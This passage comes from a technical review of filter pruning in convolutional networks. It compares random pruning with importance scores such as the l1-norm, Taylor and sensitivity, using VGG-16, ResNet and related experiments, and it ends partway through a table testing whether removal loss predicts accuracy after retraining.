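Finally, the Taylor ranking is not fully repeatable. In *Speeding Up Convolutional Networks Pruning with Coarse Ranking*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) computed it twice, with only the order and grouping of the training images differing. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but 0.78 for VGG-16 on Birds-200 and 0.69 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. A ranking that varies this much between runs cannot be expected to match removal loss closely, and small differences in rank mean little. They also hardly mattered for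 pruning. When Wang and colleagues removed the filters ranked 101 to 150 from the bottom in each round, instead of the lowest 50, VGG-16 was almost exactly as accurate after retraining.

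## Random filter removal in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Removal loss describes a trained network just after filters are removed, before any retraining. Most engineers care about the network after retraining, so a score's agreement with removal loss may matter less to them. In 2018, Mittal and colleagues pruned filters at random instead of by importance score, then retrained as usual. The randomly pruned networks were about as accurate as most of those pruned by score.

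Earlier pruning papers found that a network could lose up to half its filters and recover almost all of its accuracy, and they credited importance scores with picking out the unimportant filters. Mittal and colleagues credit the network's plasticity instead. They compare pruning to a brain injury and retraining to the treatment. If an injury destroys only tissue that does nothing, the patient should recover fully and quickly, with little treatment. They apply the same reasoning to test whether a score is good, using the initial damage, final recovery, speed of recovery and amount of data needed.

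They claim that random pruning does about as well as the published scores on all four when 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters are removed. But they expect recovery to be almost impossible when 90% are removed.

### The pruning procedure

Mittal and colleagues started with a VGG-16 that correctly classified 69% of test images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They worked from the last layer to the first, removing the same share of filters from each and retraining for one epoch (one pass through the training images) after each cut. They then retrained the whole network for 12 more epochs on a random tenth of the 1.3 million training images, because using all of them would have taken too much computation. These 12 epochs amount to about 1.2 passes through the full set. The main results are for pruning 11 of the 13 convolutional layers.

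This design makes the comparison fair. All the methods remove the same number of filters from the same layers, so the pruned networks have the same shape and differ only in which filters remain. The procedure also scores each layer just before pruning it, so no method relies on scores from an earlier version of the network.

### Accuracy after retraining

The table gives the accuracy of the pruned VGG-16 in percent. The first three columns of results are for retraining on a tenth of the images, and the last is for retraining on all of them.

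| Ranking | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.01 |
| Mean activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.62 |
| APoZ | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.06 |
| Entropy | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.35 |
| Scaled entropy | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.25 |
| Sensitivity | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.59 |
| l1-norm | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.59 |

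Mean activation and APoZ stayed within a percentage point of random choice throughout, and both entropy scores were below it in every column, so none of these four scores helped in choosing which filters to keep. The l1-norm did better than random choice at every level, by 1.7, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a tenth of the images and by 0.6 with all of them. Sensitivity did worse than random choice at every level, by up to 3.6 points. A ranking unrelated to what the network needs should match random choice on average, so the sensitivity ranking does seem to carry information, but it seems to place filters the network needs less above those it needs more.

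The amount of retraining affected accuracy more than the choice of importance score. With half the filters removed, retraining on all the images instead of a tenth of them raised the randomly pruned network's accuracy by 10 points. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst rankings from 5 points to 1.3.

Mittal and colleagues conclude from the last column that random choice and the l1-norm hardly differ, which is fair for final recovery with plenty of data. But their fourth test is about how much data a network needs, and there the l1-norm has an advantage, because its lead was four times as large when images were scarce. They instead judged this by retraining networks pruned each way on growing amounts of data. Both kinds improved as the data grew, and the researchers saw no sign that random pruning needed more.

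Almost all the networks reached their best accuracy after two epochs when retrained on a tenth of the images. This was also true with more data when filters were chosen at random or by l1-norm. Counting epochs is a fairly coarse measure of retraining speed, since even an epoch on a tenth of the images contains 130,000 of them.

They also compared random removal with ThiNet, a 2017 method that removes the filters whose absence least changes the output of the next layer. ThiNet prunes only ten layers and gives some of them an extra epoch of retraining. Under the same schedule, a network with a random half of its filters removed reached 68% accuracy, compared with 69% for ThiNet.

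### ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a deeper classifier with 16 residual blocks of three convolutional layers each. Its accuracy before pruning was 74.5%. Mittal and colleagues pruned either the first layer of each block (16 layers in total) or the first two (32 layers). To save computation, they tested only random choice and the l1-norm, the two rankings they considered best on VGG-16, and retrained on a tenth of the images.

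| Ranking | Layers pruned | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 72.2 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| l1-norm | 16 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| Random | 32 | 69.6 | 63.7 | 51.8 |
| l1-norm | 32 | 69.1 | 63.3 | 51.4 |

On ResNet-50, random choice did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the one score that had beaten it on VGG-16 lost its advantage. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, since it cancels the overall size of a filter's weights, and ResNet-50 has it while the standard VGG-16 does not. It can't be the whole explanation, because weight norm still agreed fairly well with removal loss in the closely related ResNet-101.

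### Pruning for 52 classes

An engineer often needs a network for only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If some filters serve only those classes, a score computed on images of those classes should identify them, and random choice should do badly. Mittal and colleagues tested this on the 52 ImageNet classes that correspond to the 20 object categories in Pascal VOC, a standard object detection dataset. A VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes correctly classified 74% of the test images from the 52 classes, compared with 87% for a VGG-16 trained on those classes alone.

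Their class-specific score averages sensitivity over only the training images from the 52 classes. They pruned the large network by this score and by the others, then retrained it on images of those classes.

| Ranking | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.9 | 82.0 | 69.2 |
| Mean activation | 86.6 | 81.6 | 69.8 |
| APoZ | 85.8 | 81.1 | 70.0 |
| Entropy | 86.0 | 80.2 | 68.4 |
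| Scaled entropy | 86.3 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Sensitivity | 84.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| Class-specific sensitivity | 85.7 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
| l1-norm | 86.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 |

The score designed for this task did worse than random choice at all three levels. It did slightly better than ordinary sensitivity, so restricting it to relevant images helped somewhat. The problem seems to be the gradient itself.

This may be because gradients are small on images that the network already classifies well. For a classifier of this kind, the loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the network's output for the right class, before the softmax, is p − 1. This is −0.01 when p is 99% and −0.9, or 90 times as large, when p is 10%. Every gradient further back in the network passes through such factors, so images that the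 network handles well contribute almost nothing to the average. A filter that reliably supports correct answers about dogs can therefore score low, while one that is active when the network mistakes a dog for something else can score high. This fits the finding of Prakash and colleagues that gradients are low for filters that have already learned a useful feature.

Mittal and colleagues take the gap between 74% and 87% as evidence that the large network carries excess information about the other 948 classes. With a quarter of their filters removed, the pruned networks came close to 87%. The pruning may not have caused any of that gain, because a network retrained on 52 classes learns to stop predicting the other 948, and that alone removes many possible mistakes. An unpruned network retrained on the same images would have been the natural control.

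### Object detection

A pruned network might recover on its old task and still have lost something that a new task requires. To check this, Mittal and colleagues used their pruned VGG-16 networks as the base of Faster R-CNN, a system that finds and labels the objects in a photograph, and trained the system on Pascal VOC. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. The detector scored 0.66 with the unpruned base. With half the filters removed, it scored 0.600 for random choice, 0.601 for mean activation, 0.598 for APoZ, 0.608 for the l1-norm and 0.584 for entropy.

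The class-specific score also did poorly here, giving the worst detector at every pruning level when the base came from a network pruned and retrained for the 52 relevant classes. At 50% pruning, the detector scored 0.568, against 0.580 with random choice. The specialised base had no general benefit over one retrained on all 1,000 classes. The detector performed the same even when Mittal and colleagues used a base trained on 52 random classes unrelated to Pascal VOC. However, training the detector takes 70,000 updates, which gives it ample opportunity to rebuild whatever the base is missing. The detection results are therefore more evidence of plasticity, and we cannot tell from them which filters the original classifier was using.

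In another experiment, Mittal and colleagues randomly pruned a fully trained detector. With half the filters removed and some retraining, its precision was 0.648, and it processed 13 images per second instead of 7.5. They reported no detector pruned by importance scores for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether the scores identify the filters a network needs.

### Single runs and missing error bars

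Mittal and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting, with no error bars and no mention of repeated random draws. These omissions matter most for the random baseline, because there are more than 10^152 ways to keep 256 of 512 filters and any one draw may be lucky or unlucky. The results show some sign of noise. With 25% of the filters removed, the l1-norm produced the most accurate classifier on ImageNet but the worst detector, at 0.628 against 0.647 for random choice. At 50% and 75%, it produced the best detector.

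Later work gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. In *Network Pruning That Matters*, Le and Hua (2021) repeated some of their ImageNet runs on ResNet-34, another residual network, and found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.08 points. If the noise here is similar, both the 0.6-point lead of the l1-norm on VGG-16 and the 0.4 to 0.8-point lead of random choice on ResNet-50 are probably real. But those runs removed only 2% to 11% of the network's weights, and random draws that remove half the filters from most layers may well vary more.

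The same experiments also show that the retraining method can easily affect accuracy more than the choice of score does. Le and Hua changed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, so that it rose to a high value and then fell. In the heavier of their two ResNet-34 pruning settings, this raised the accuracy of l1-norm pruning from 72.50% to 73.14%, while random pruning with the new schedule reached 73.05%. A paper that compared random pruning under the new schedule with the older published l1-norm figure would find random pruning clearly ahead. On CIFAR images, random pruning did worse than l1-norm pruning when both used identical retraining.

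Other comparisons since 2018 disagree about whether random choice works as well as importance scores. *SBPF* (2022) fixed the number of filters in each layer and found no obvious difference between random choice and weight norms after careful retraining. In *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (2020), removing 65% of a VGG-13's filters in one round lowered its CIFAR-100 accuracy by 5.7 points with random choice and 1.7 points with a norm-based score, but the two performed equally well on ResNet-56. Scores that rank filters across the whole network also determine how many are removed from each layer, whereas the design of Mittal and colleagues does not let scores affect that number.

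How the cuts are spread over the layers can matter as much as the score used to choose filters. A longer version of the study, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), pruned filters at random but set the share removed from each layer in proportion to the layer's width. Accuracy was 67.58%, compared with 67.01% when every layer lost the same share. The l1-norm reached 67.59% with equal shares, so changing the shares helped random pruning almost as much as switching to the l1-norm did.

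### Where the recovery takes place

The longer paper also retrains different parts of VGG-16, keeping the rest fixed, to find which layers have to change for the network to recover after losing half its filters. VGG-16's last layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from the entire previous layer, and they turn the final feature maps into a choice of class.

| Layers retrained | Accuracy |
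|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |
| Neighbouring layers only | 57.9% |
| All convolutional layers | 66.23% |
| All layers | 67% |

The 8% is perhaps the most informative number in either paper, because it suggests that the network was using the removed filters. The network was almost useless until its convolutional filters had changed, and once they had, retraining the fully connected layers as well added less than a point. If the removed filters had done nothing, the remaining ones would still have produced usable feature maps, and the final layers would have needed little or no adjustment. Some of the damage may be spoofing rather than lost information, since removing half of a layer's maps also shifts the totals that the next layer receives. Even small changes to the convolutional layers could correct that shift.

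The filters left after random pruning are still useful. A VGG-16 trained from scratch with half the usual number of filters reached only 61.9%, about 5 points below the randomly pruned network. The comparison slightly favours the pruned network, because the small one had half the filters in all 13 convolutional layers and the pruned one in only 11. Later studies found that networks trained from scratch can catch up if they train for long enough. Averaging filters together, instead of choosing which ones to keep, gave 65.76%, only 1.25 points less than random choice.

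They also plotted the l1-norms of the filters in the eleventh layer, and found that the distribution of the retained filters' norms drifted back towards a bell shape during retraining. Pruning by l1-norm cuts off the low end of such a distribution, so a return to a bell shape means that some filters that had ranked high now rank low. A filter's rank therefore seems to depend on which other filters are present. If a small norm instead marked a filter as unnecessary, retraining would be producing new unnecessary filters in a layer that had just lost half its capacity, which seems less likely.

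In *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) used l1-norm to prune a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, then tracked what four randomly chosen surviving filters responded to during retraining. Every 100 updates, they started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels to maximize each filter's activation. For most of the four, the resulting image changed dramatically during retraining, in one case from something like a cat to something like a deer. Qin and colleagues conclude that retraining rebuilds the remaining filters to compensate for the removed ones.

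Four filters judged by eye are a small sample, and filters may change during any further training. Qin and colleagues' own pruning method provides a partial control. It groups filters with similar pictures and removes more from the larger groups. This did less damage than pruning by l1-norm, and in the example they show, the surviving filter kept its picture throughout retraining. This suggests that filters take on new roles mainly when pruning has removed something that has no copy elsewhere. Many of the high-norm filters kept by l1-norm pruning had nearly identical pictures, which suggests that the l1-norm does not detect redundancy.

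### Replaceable filters and unused filters

The central argument of Mittal and colleagues is sound as a criticism of earlier papers. If choosing filters at random leads to the same final accuracy as choosing them by score, that accuracy is not evidence that the score found the unimportant filters, or that it failed to find them.

Suppose a layer has ten filters, five useful and five idle, and five are to be removed. Pruning with a perfect importance score removes the five idle filters, and the network loses nothing. Random pruning removes k useful filters and 5 − k idle ones, which leaves k idle filters, exactly enough to replace the useful ones that were removed. If retraining can turn an idle filter into a useful one, both networks end up with five useful filters and the same accuracy, even though only the score distinguished the useful filters from the idle ones.

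The two engineers would see a difference just after the cut, when pruning by the perfect score has done no damage and pruning at random has. So the first of the four tests, initial damage, bears most directly on whether the scores identify filters the network uses. Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy after each cut and before the next round of retraining. They found that random pruning did no more damage than pruning by the scores, except in the first four layers, where pruning by the l1-norm did less. They suggest that these layers need care because they have few filters, 64 or 128 each compared with up to 512 in later layers, and they recommend not pruning them at all.

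This is stronger evidence against the scores than equal recovery is, but it has a weakness. The procedure works backwards and retrains after every layer, so only the first cut was made in the original network. By the time the procedure reached the first four layers, the network had lost filters from all the other pruned layers and had been retrained for an epoch after each loss. That retraining could have made idle filters useful, leaving few idle ones to identify. The networks being compared also differed by then, since each had lost different filters in the later layers. The exception for the first four layers may therefore have less to do with their small size than with their being pruned last. Li and colleagues found that the l1-norm did better than random choice in most layers, but they pruned each layer of an intact network separately.

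Two experiments give direct evidence that a network can use units heavily and still learn to do without them. Hu and colleagues' VGG-16 lost almost half its accuracy and then recovered completely. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) describe a more extreme case in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. Then they ranked its neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false ones, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining.

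Removing any half of a model's neurons may cause such a collapse, so it does not prove that the ranking found the right neurons. In DistilGPT2, another small model, Lo and colleagues found that removing a random half did more damage than removing the top half. They also describe tracking concepts in the pruned neurons during retraining, so some of the recovery may have taken place in the zeroed neurons themselves, which is impossible when a filter is deleted.

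The random-pruning results make it very unlikely that VGG-16 has many filters that are both important for its overall accuracy and irreplaceable even with retraining. If each of the 11 pruned layers had just one such filter, removing a random half of each of those layers would spare all 11 with a probability of only 1 in 2,048. Yet the randomly pruned network came within about 2 points of its original accuracy when retrained on all the images.

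Some filters could still matter to only a few classes. Each ImageNet class makes up a thousandth of the test images, so a network that is right 69% of the time loses about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy if it stops recognising an average class altogether. The 2-point drop could therefore come from losing nearly 30 classes completely or from a slight decline in all of them, and overall accuracy doesn't show which.

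## Channel-pruning criteria compared at equal network size

Mittal and colleagues removed the same share of filters from every layer they pruned, so the scores determined only which filters stayed. An engineer also has to choose each layer's width, the number of filters it keeps. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, let the widths vary and compared six scores on networks that needed roughly the same amount of computation. (A channel is a feature map, so channel pruning is filter pruning.) No score was clearly best, and the plain l1- and l2-norms did about as well as the newer scores.

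Li and colleagues chose the layer widths at random, which is what "random" in their title refers to, and then used a score to choose the filters within each layer. Mittal and colleagues instead fixed the widths and chose the filters at random. Because Li and colleagues' study has no baseline with randomly chosen filters, it can show that six scores are about equally good, but not whether any of them is better than chance.

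### Random widths and ranked filters

To prune a network to 70% of its computation, Li and colleagues first score all its filters. For each layer, they then draw a share of filters to keep, between about 70% and 100%, and delete the lowest-scoring filters to reach that share. They accept only draws whose total computation is within about two percentage points of the target. The standard population is 100 draws.

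A freshly pruned network is often too damaged to judge. Removing 30% of the computation from MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, can raise its error to 90%. Retraining 100 candidates would take too long, so Li and colleagues make a quick repair, layer by layer, by finding the matrix X that minimises

‖F_o − X F_p‖²

F_p holds the pruned layer's feature maps, and F_o holds the maps the same filters produced in the original network. Finding X is an ordinary least-squares problem, and X can be merged into the layer's weights, so the repair adds no computation. They then measure accuracy, retrain the best five candidates for five epochs, and retrain the best of those for 25 epochs on ImageNet or 50 on CIFAR.

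### Six scores on four networks

Besides the l1-norm, the comparison includes the l2-norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and the 2019 version of the Taylor score. Under the geometric-median score, a filter is unimportant if it is similar to the others in its layer. Empirical sensitivity measures how much a feature map contributes to the next layer's totals, relative to the other maps. The KL score measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a single filter is switched off. It is closely related to removal loss and just as slow to compute.

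The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The column headings show how much of the original computation remains.

| Score | VGG-16, 70% | ResNet-18, 70% | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-50, 70% | MobileNetV2, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 73.37 | 69.76 | 69.76 | 76.15 | 71.88 |
| l1-norm | 72.86 | 67.92 | 65.02 | 75.23 | 67.78 |
| l2-norm | 72.99 | 68.31 | 64.82 | 75.67 | 68.16 |
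| Geometric median | 72.04 | 68.24 | 65.50 | 75.35 | 68.11 |
| Taylor | 72.96 | 68.24 | 65.34 | 75.31 | 67.91 |
| Empirical sensitivity | 73.24 | 68.34 | 64.66 | 75.34 | 68.07 |
| KL | 72.78 | 68.10 | 64.90 | 75.34 | 68.04 |

Averaged over the five columns, the scores range from 69.76% for the l1-norm to 69.99% for the l2-norm. The order also changes from column to column. Empirical sensitivity is best on ResNet-18 at 70% of the computation and worst on the same network at 50%, while the geometric median is worst on VGG-16 and best on ResNet-18 at 50%. On CIFAR-100, the Taylor score came last on ResNet-20 and first on ResNet-56. The KL score never came first on ImageNet, so measuring each filter's effect directly brought no visible advantage after retraining. (A later study of 37,000 pruned models examines that relationship in detail.)

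Some of the remaining differences probably have little to do with the scores. Each score ended up with its own randomly drawn layer widths, and networks with equal computation can have different numbers of weights. On ResNet-18 at 50%, the pruned networks had between 6.74 and 8.04 million weights, and their weight counts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.71 on VGG-16 but only 0.07 on ResNet-18 at 70%, and six networks is a small sample for a correlation. The length of retraining also affects accuracy. Extending it from 25 to 100 epochs improved ResNet-50 by 0.75 points, more than the accuracy gap between the best and worst importance scores on that network.

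*SPRUNN* (2026) proposes a score based on the relative positions of a layer's filters and reports better accuracy with it than with the geometric median, cosine similarity or the l2-norm. Bingham and Helmich (2026), in *Bonsai*, found that criteria have different effects on different models. This fits the reversals in the table, so the best score for one network may well not be the best for another.

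### Similar rankings and nearly equal scores

One possible reason for the tie is that the scores rank filters similarly. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared the l1-norm, the l2-norm and two versions of the geometric-median score. In most layers, Spearman's correlation between the rankings was above 0.9. In the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, the same eight of 128 filters were the first to be pruned under all four scores. In the twelfth layer of ResNet-18, the l1- and l2-norms shared only five of their first eight.

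Huang and colleagues explain this by assuming that the trained filters in a layer are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, in which all weights have nearly the same variance and are almost uncorrelated. The geometric median of such filters, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, lies close to zero. A filter's distance from it is then almost the same as the filter's l2-norm, so the geometric-median score, which is meant to find filters that others could replace, mostly measures how large a filter's weights are.

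Under the same assumption, that the weights in large filters are independent and normally distributed, the rank correlation between the filters' l1- and l2-norms is about 0.93. Untrained random weights would have the same correlation, so it is not evidence that either norm measures importance.

Huang and colleagues tested several consequences of the assumption, and most layers passed. The failures were mainly in early layers with few filters. When the researchers widened VGG-16's second layer from 64 filters to 256, it passed every test and the rankings agreed more closely.

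They also found that scores within a layer can be too close together to separate the filters. Suppose a filter has d weights with standard deviation σ. Under the assumption, its l2-norm averages about σ√d and has a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. A late filter in VGG-16 has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights, so the norms in its layer would average 68σ and typically differ from that by only 1%. The lowest-ranked filter would have a norm only slightly below the average, and there would be no separate group of filters with norms near zero.

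Huang and colleagues measure this closeness by dividing the variance of the scores by their mean. They conclude that the l2-norm has the problem in VGG-16 but the l1-norm does not, that the Taylor score and the batch normalisation scale γ have it in the deeper layers, and that entropy and APoZ separate filters well. But their ratio depends on the units of the score, so doubling every score doubles the ratio even though the ranking stays the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean avoids this. It gives 0.76/√d for the l1-norm and 0.71/√d for the l2-norm, so scores under the two norms are about equally close together.

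In another experiment, Huang and colleagues chose scores that were nearly equal within most layers of two VGG networks. They removed a random 10% or 20% of each layer's filters, retrained on CIFAR-100 and repeated this 20 times. If equal scores meant equal importance, the results should have been similar. For the l2-norm with 20% removed, the best and worst VGG-16 differed by 1.46 points, and they infer that the scores may not represent importance. But the range of 20 runs is usually almost four standard deviations, so a range of 1.46 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports a standard deviation of 0.28 for a pruned and retrained VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary variation between training runs may therefore explain much of the difference.

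Similar rankings can explain why the norms and the geometric median tied, but probably not the whole table. Huang and colleagues found that the Taylor scores and γ agreed strongly with the norms in some layers but not in others, and that two versions of the Taylor score could disagree with each other. If scores choose different filters and the networks still end up equally accurate, the choice of filters must have little effect on final accuracy.

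### Pruned networks trained from scratch

Liu and colleagues tested this more drastically. They kept the layer widths of a pruned network, replaced its surviving weights with random ones, and trained it from scratch. If the surviving filters were valuable, a network that kept them should perform better than the one trained from scratch.

An epoch takes less computation in a small network, so Liu and colleagues trained each small network once for as many epochs as the large one and once for enough epochs to use about the same computation, with a limit of twice as many epochs on ImageNet. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy from the unpruned network, in percentage points. Feature reconstruction, like ThiNet, chooses filters by their effect on the next layer.

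| Network and pruning method | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, l1-norm, lighter pruning | −0.75 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| ResNet-34, l1-norm, heavier pruning | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.40 |
| VGG-16, ThiNet | −1.23 | −2.75 | +0.21 |
| VGG-16, feature reconstruction | −2.67 | −3.46 | −0.51 |
| ResNet-50, feature reconstruction | −3.25 | −1.55 | −1.07 |

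With the longer training, the network with random initial weights did better in every row. The last three rows are less reliable, because their retrained networks come from the original papers and were trained with different software. But the ResNet-34 results show the same advantage, and Liu and colleagues did all of that training themselves. Retraining for longer does not seem to close the gap, at least on CIFAR-10, where extending the retraining of a VGG-16 from 40 to 160 epochs changed its accuracy from 93.40% to 93.45%.

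These results seem to conflict with the half-width VGG-16 in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, which reached only 61.9% from scratch while the randomly pruned network reached 67%. Training budget could explain much of the difference. In the table, both VGG-16 networks score lower than their retrained versions with the same number of epochs, and doubling the epochs improves each by about three points. The earlier study does not report how long its half-width network was trained, but if it had the usual number of epochs, a similar gain would bring it to about 65%. The remaining two-point gap is not surprising, because the pruned network had many extra epochs after its original training.

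Training from scratch does not always match pruning and retraining. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the individual weights from ResNet-50 instead of whole filters, retraining gave 76.09% accuracy, compared with 74.91% for the longer training from scratch. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods also beat training from scratch, particularly those that adjust the weights and choose what to prune at the same time during training.

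### Pruning the widest layer

If the choice of surviving filters matters so little, the layer widths may matter more. A score can be right about every filter and still lead to a bad cut. Suppose a narrow layer has 4 filters that each contribute 1 to the layer's work, and the layer needs a total of 4. A wide layer has 20 filters that each contribute 2, and it needs a total of 20. Ranking all the filters together puts the narrow layer's filters at the bottom, so they are pruned first, even though removing any of them does damage and the wide layer could lose any 10 of its filters without harm.

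Wang, Li and Wang (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Pruning with Structural Redundancy Reduction*, treat each filter's contribution as a positive random quantity and say that a layer performs well if its contributions add up to more than a fixed threshold. If the average contribution does not shrink and the contributions are mostly uncorrelated, a wide enough layer will almost certainly stay above the threshold after losing a filter, even a random one. They conclude that removing a random filter from such a layer is better than removing the least important filter in the whole network.

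Much of that conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. The threshold does not depend on the layer's width, so a very wide layer has spare capacity by definition. The probability that the lowest-ranked filter is in a given layer is also assumed to be proportional to that layer's width, so the ranking cannot detect a redundant layer. Finally, a model in which filters' contributions add up cannot describe redundant copies, such as filters C and D in the four-filter network.

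In *Investigating Channel Pruning through Structural Redundancy Reduction*, an earlier version of the work, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) made one layer of AlexNet or VGG-16 four times as wide. They then compared removing random filters from that layer with removing the filters that had the lowest Taylor scores across all layers. Random removal did better in all four cases, until 81% of the widened layer's filters were gone in one case and 95% in the other three. However, the widened layer was artificially redundant, which is exactly the situation the argument describes.

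Results on ordinary networks were mixed. On a standard AlexNet, removing random filters from whichever layers were widest still beat the Taylor ranking across all layers. On a standard VGG-16 trained on Birds-200, random removal from the widest layers did worse than the Taylor ranking. Removing the filters with the lowest Taylor scores from the widest layers beat both methods, so on this network the score helped to choose filters within a layer. The choice of filters may have mattered because retraining was short, at 500 updates for every 50 filters removed.

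With longer retraining, the choice of filters made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues fixed the layer widths of an AlexNet, removed 30% of its computation and retrained it for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 75.99% after removing the filters with the smallest weights, 75.95% using the Taylor score, 75.84% using mean activation and 75.82% choosing filters at random.

The method for setting the layer widths looks for filters that resemble each other. It scales every filter to length 1, which also removes the rescaling problem, and builds a graph for each layer that links any two filters close together. A layer counts as redundant if it has many filters but few separate groups, and if a few filters have links to all the rest. The method repeatedly deletes a random filter from the most redundant layer's graph and measures redundancy again. It keeps only the final filter counts from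 this process and uses the l1-norm to choose which filters to remove from the real network.

On ResNet-50, this gave 75.76% accuracy on ImageNet with 44% of the computation removed, compared with 71.24% when Wang and colleagues removed the smallest filters in equal shares from every layer. The 4.5-point difference probably overstates how much the layer widths help, because two other methods that use equal shares did better than 71.24% in the same comparison. Soft filter pruning reached 74.61% and the geometric-median method 75.03%, both with about 42% of the computation removed.

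### Widths without the filters

A score that ranks filters across the whole network determines both the width of each layer and which filters stay. Liu and colleagues separated these effects using Network Slimming, a method that pushes the batch normalisation scales γ towards zero during training and then removes the filters with the lowest γ across the network. They kept only the resulting widths and trained networks of that shape from random weights, so any advantage had to come from the widths.

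The advantage was large for VGG networks, some of which matched the accuracy of evenly pruned ones with a fifth as many weights. The layer widths were also consistent across runs. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the filters from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the second, third and fourth layers kept nearly all their filters, while the eleventh kept about 48 of 512, with a standard deviation of 3 over five runs. Widths averaged from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also worked well for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, although no filter in one network corresponds to a filter in the other. On ResNets and DenseNets, pruning often removed similar shares from each part of the network, and the resulting widths were not much better than even ones.

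The VGG-16 scores thus show that a network with about 48 filters in the eleventh layer can learn the task. The original network may still have used all 512 filters in that layer, and a network trained with 48 may distribute the computation differently. The low γ values also result partly from Network Slimming itself, which penalises large γ values throughout training.

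## Removal loss tested as a guide to performance after retraining

Researchers designed many importance scores to approximate removal loss, on the assumption that the best filters to prune are those whose removal does the least damage. That assumption may be wrong if networks end up about equally accurate whichever score picks the filters. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained 37,000 pruned models to test whether removing the filters that do the least damage also produces the best networks after retraining. It usually did in a very small, lightly pruned network, but in standard image classifiers that had lost half their filters, the damage from removal had almost no connection to performance after retraining.

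Feng and colleagues start each test with a trained network and a mask, which is a list of filters to remove. They remove those filters, record the loss on the training images, retrain the network and record its accuracy on the test images. They repeat this with many masks of the same size, always starting from the same trained network, so ranking masks by this loss is the same as ranking them by removal loss. All the filters in a mask are removed together, so the loss includes the interactions that single-filter scores leave out. The loss is also measured directly, so a poor result cannot be explained by the errors of estimates such as the Taylor score.

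### Kendall's τ, anomalies and counterexamples

Kendall's τ compares every possible pair of masks. A pair is concordant if the mask with the higher loss also has the higher final accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n masks,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

If removal loss is a good guide, τ should be close to −1, because a lower loss should go with higher accuracy after retraining. Feng and colleagues call removal loss valid only if τ is below −0.2 and chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

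They also use two simpler measures. The anomaly ratio is the share of masks that give higher accuracy after retraining than the mask with the lowest removal loss. The counterexample ratio is the share of pairs of masks in which the one with the lower removal loss gives lower accuracy after retraining.

Suppose four masks have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and final accuracies of 90%, 93%, 91% and 88%. Two of the four have higher final accuracy than the lowest-loss mask, so the anomaly ratio is 50%. In two of the six pairs, the mask with the lower loss has the lower accuracy, so the counterexample ratio is 33%, and τ is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

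Without ties, the counterexample ratio always equals (1 + τ)/2, so it adds no information beyond τ. The anomaly ratio does add information, but it depends entirely on one mask's rank in final accuracy. If removal loss were unrelated to final accuracy, that mask would be equally likely to have any rank, and the anomaly ratio would be 25% or less a quarter of the time.

### Every mask in a small network

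LeNet5-Mini is a tiny handwritten-digit classifier with ten filters in each of its three convolutional layers. There are only 45 ways to remove two filters from a layer and 252 ways to remove five, so Feng and colleagues could try them all. The table gives τ between removal loss and final accuracy when they pruned a single layer.

| Share of filters removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
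|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 30% | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
| 40% | −0.48 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 60% | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

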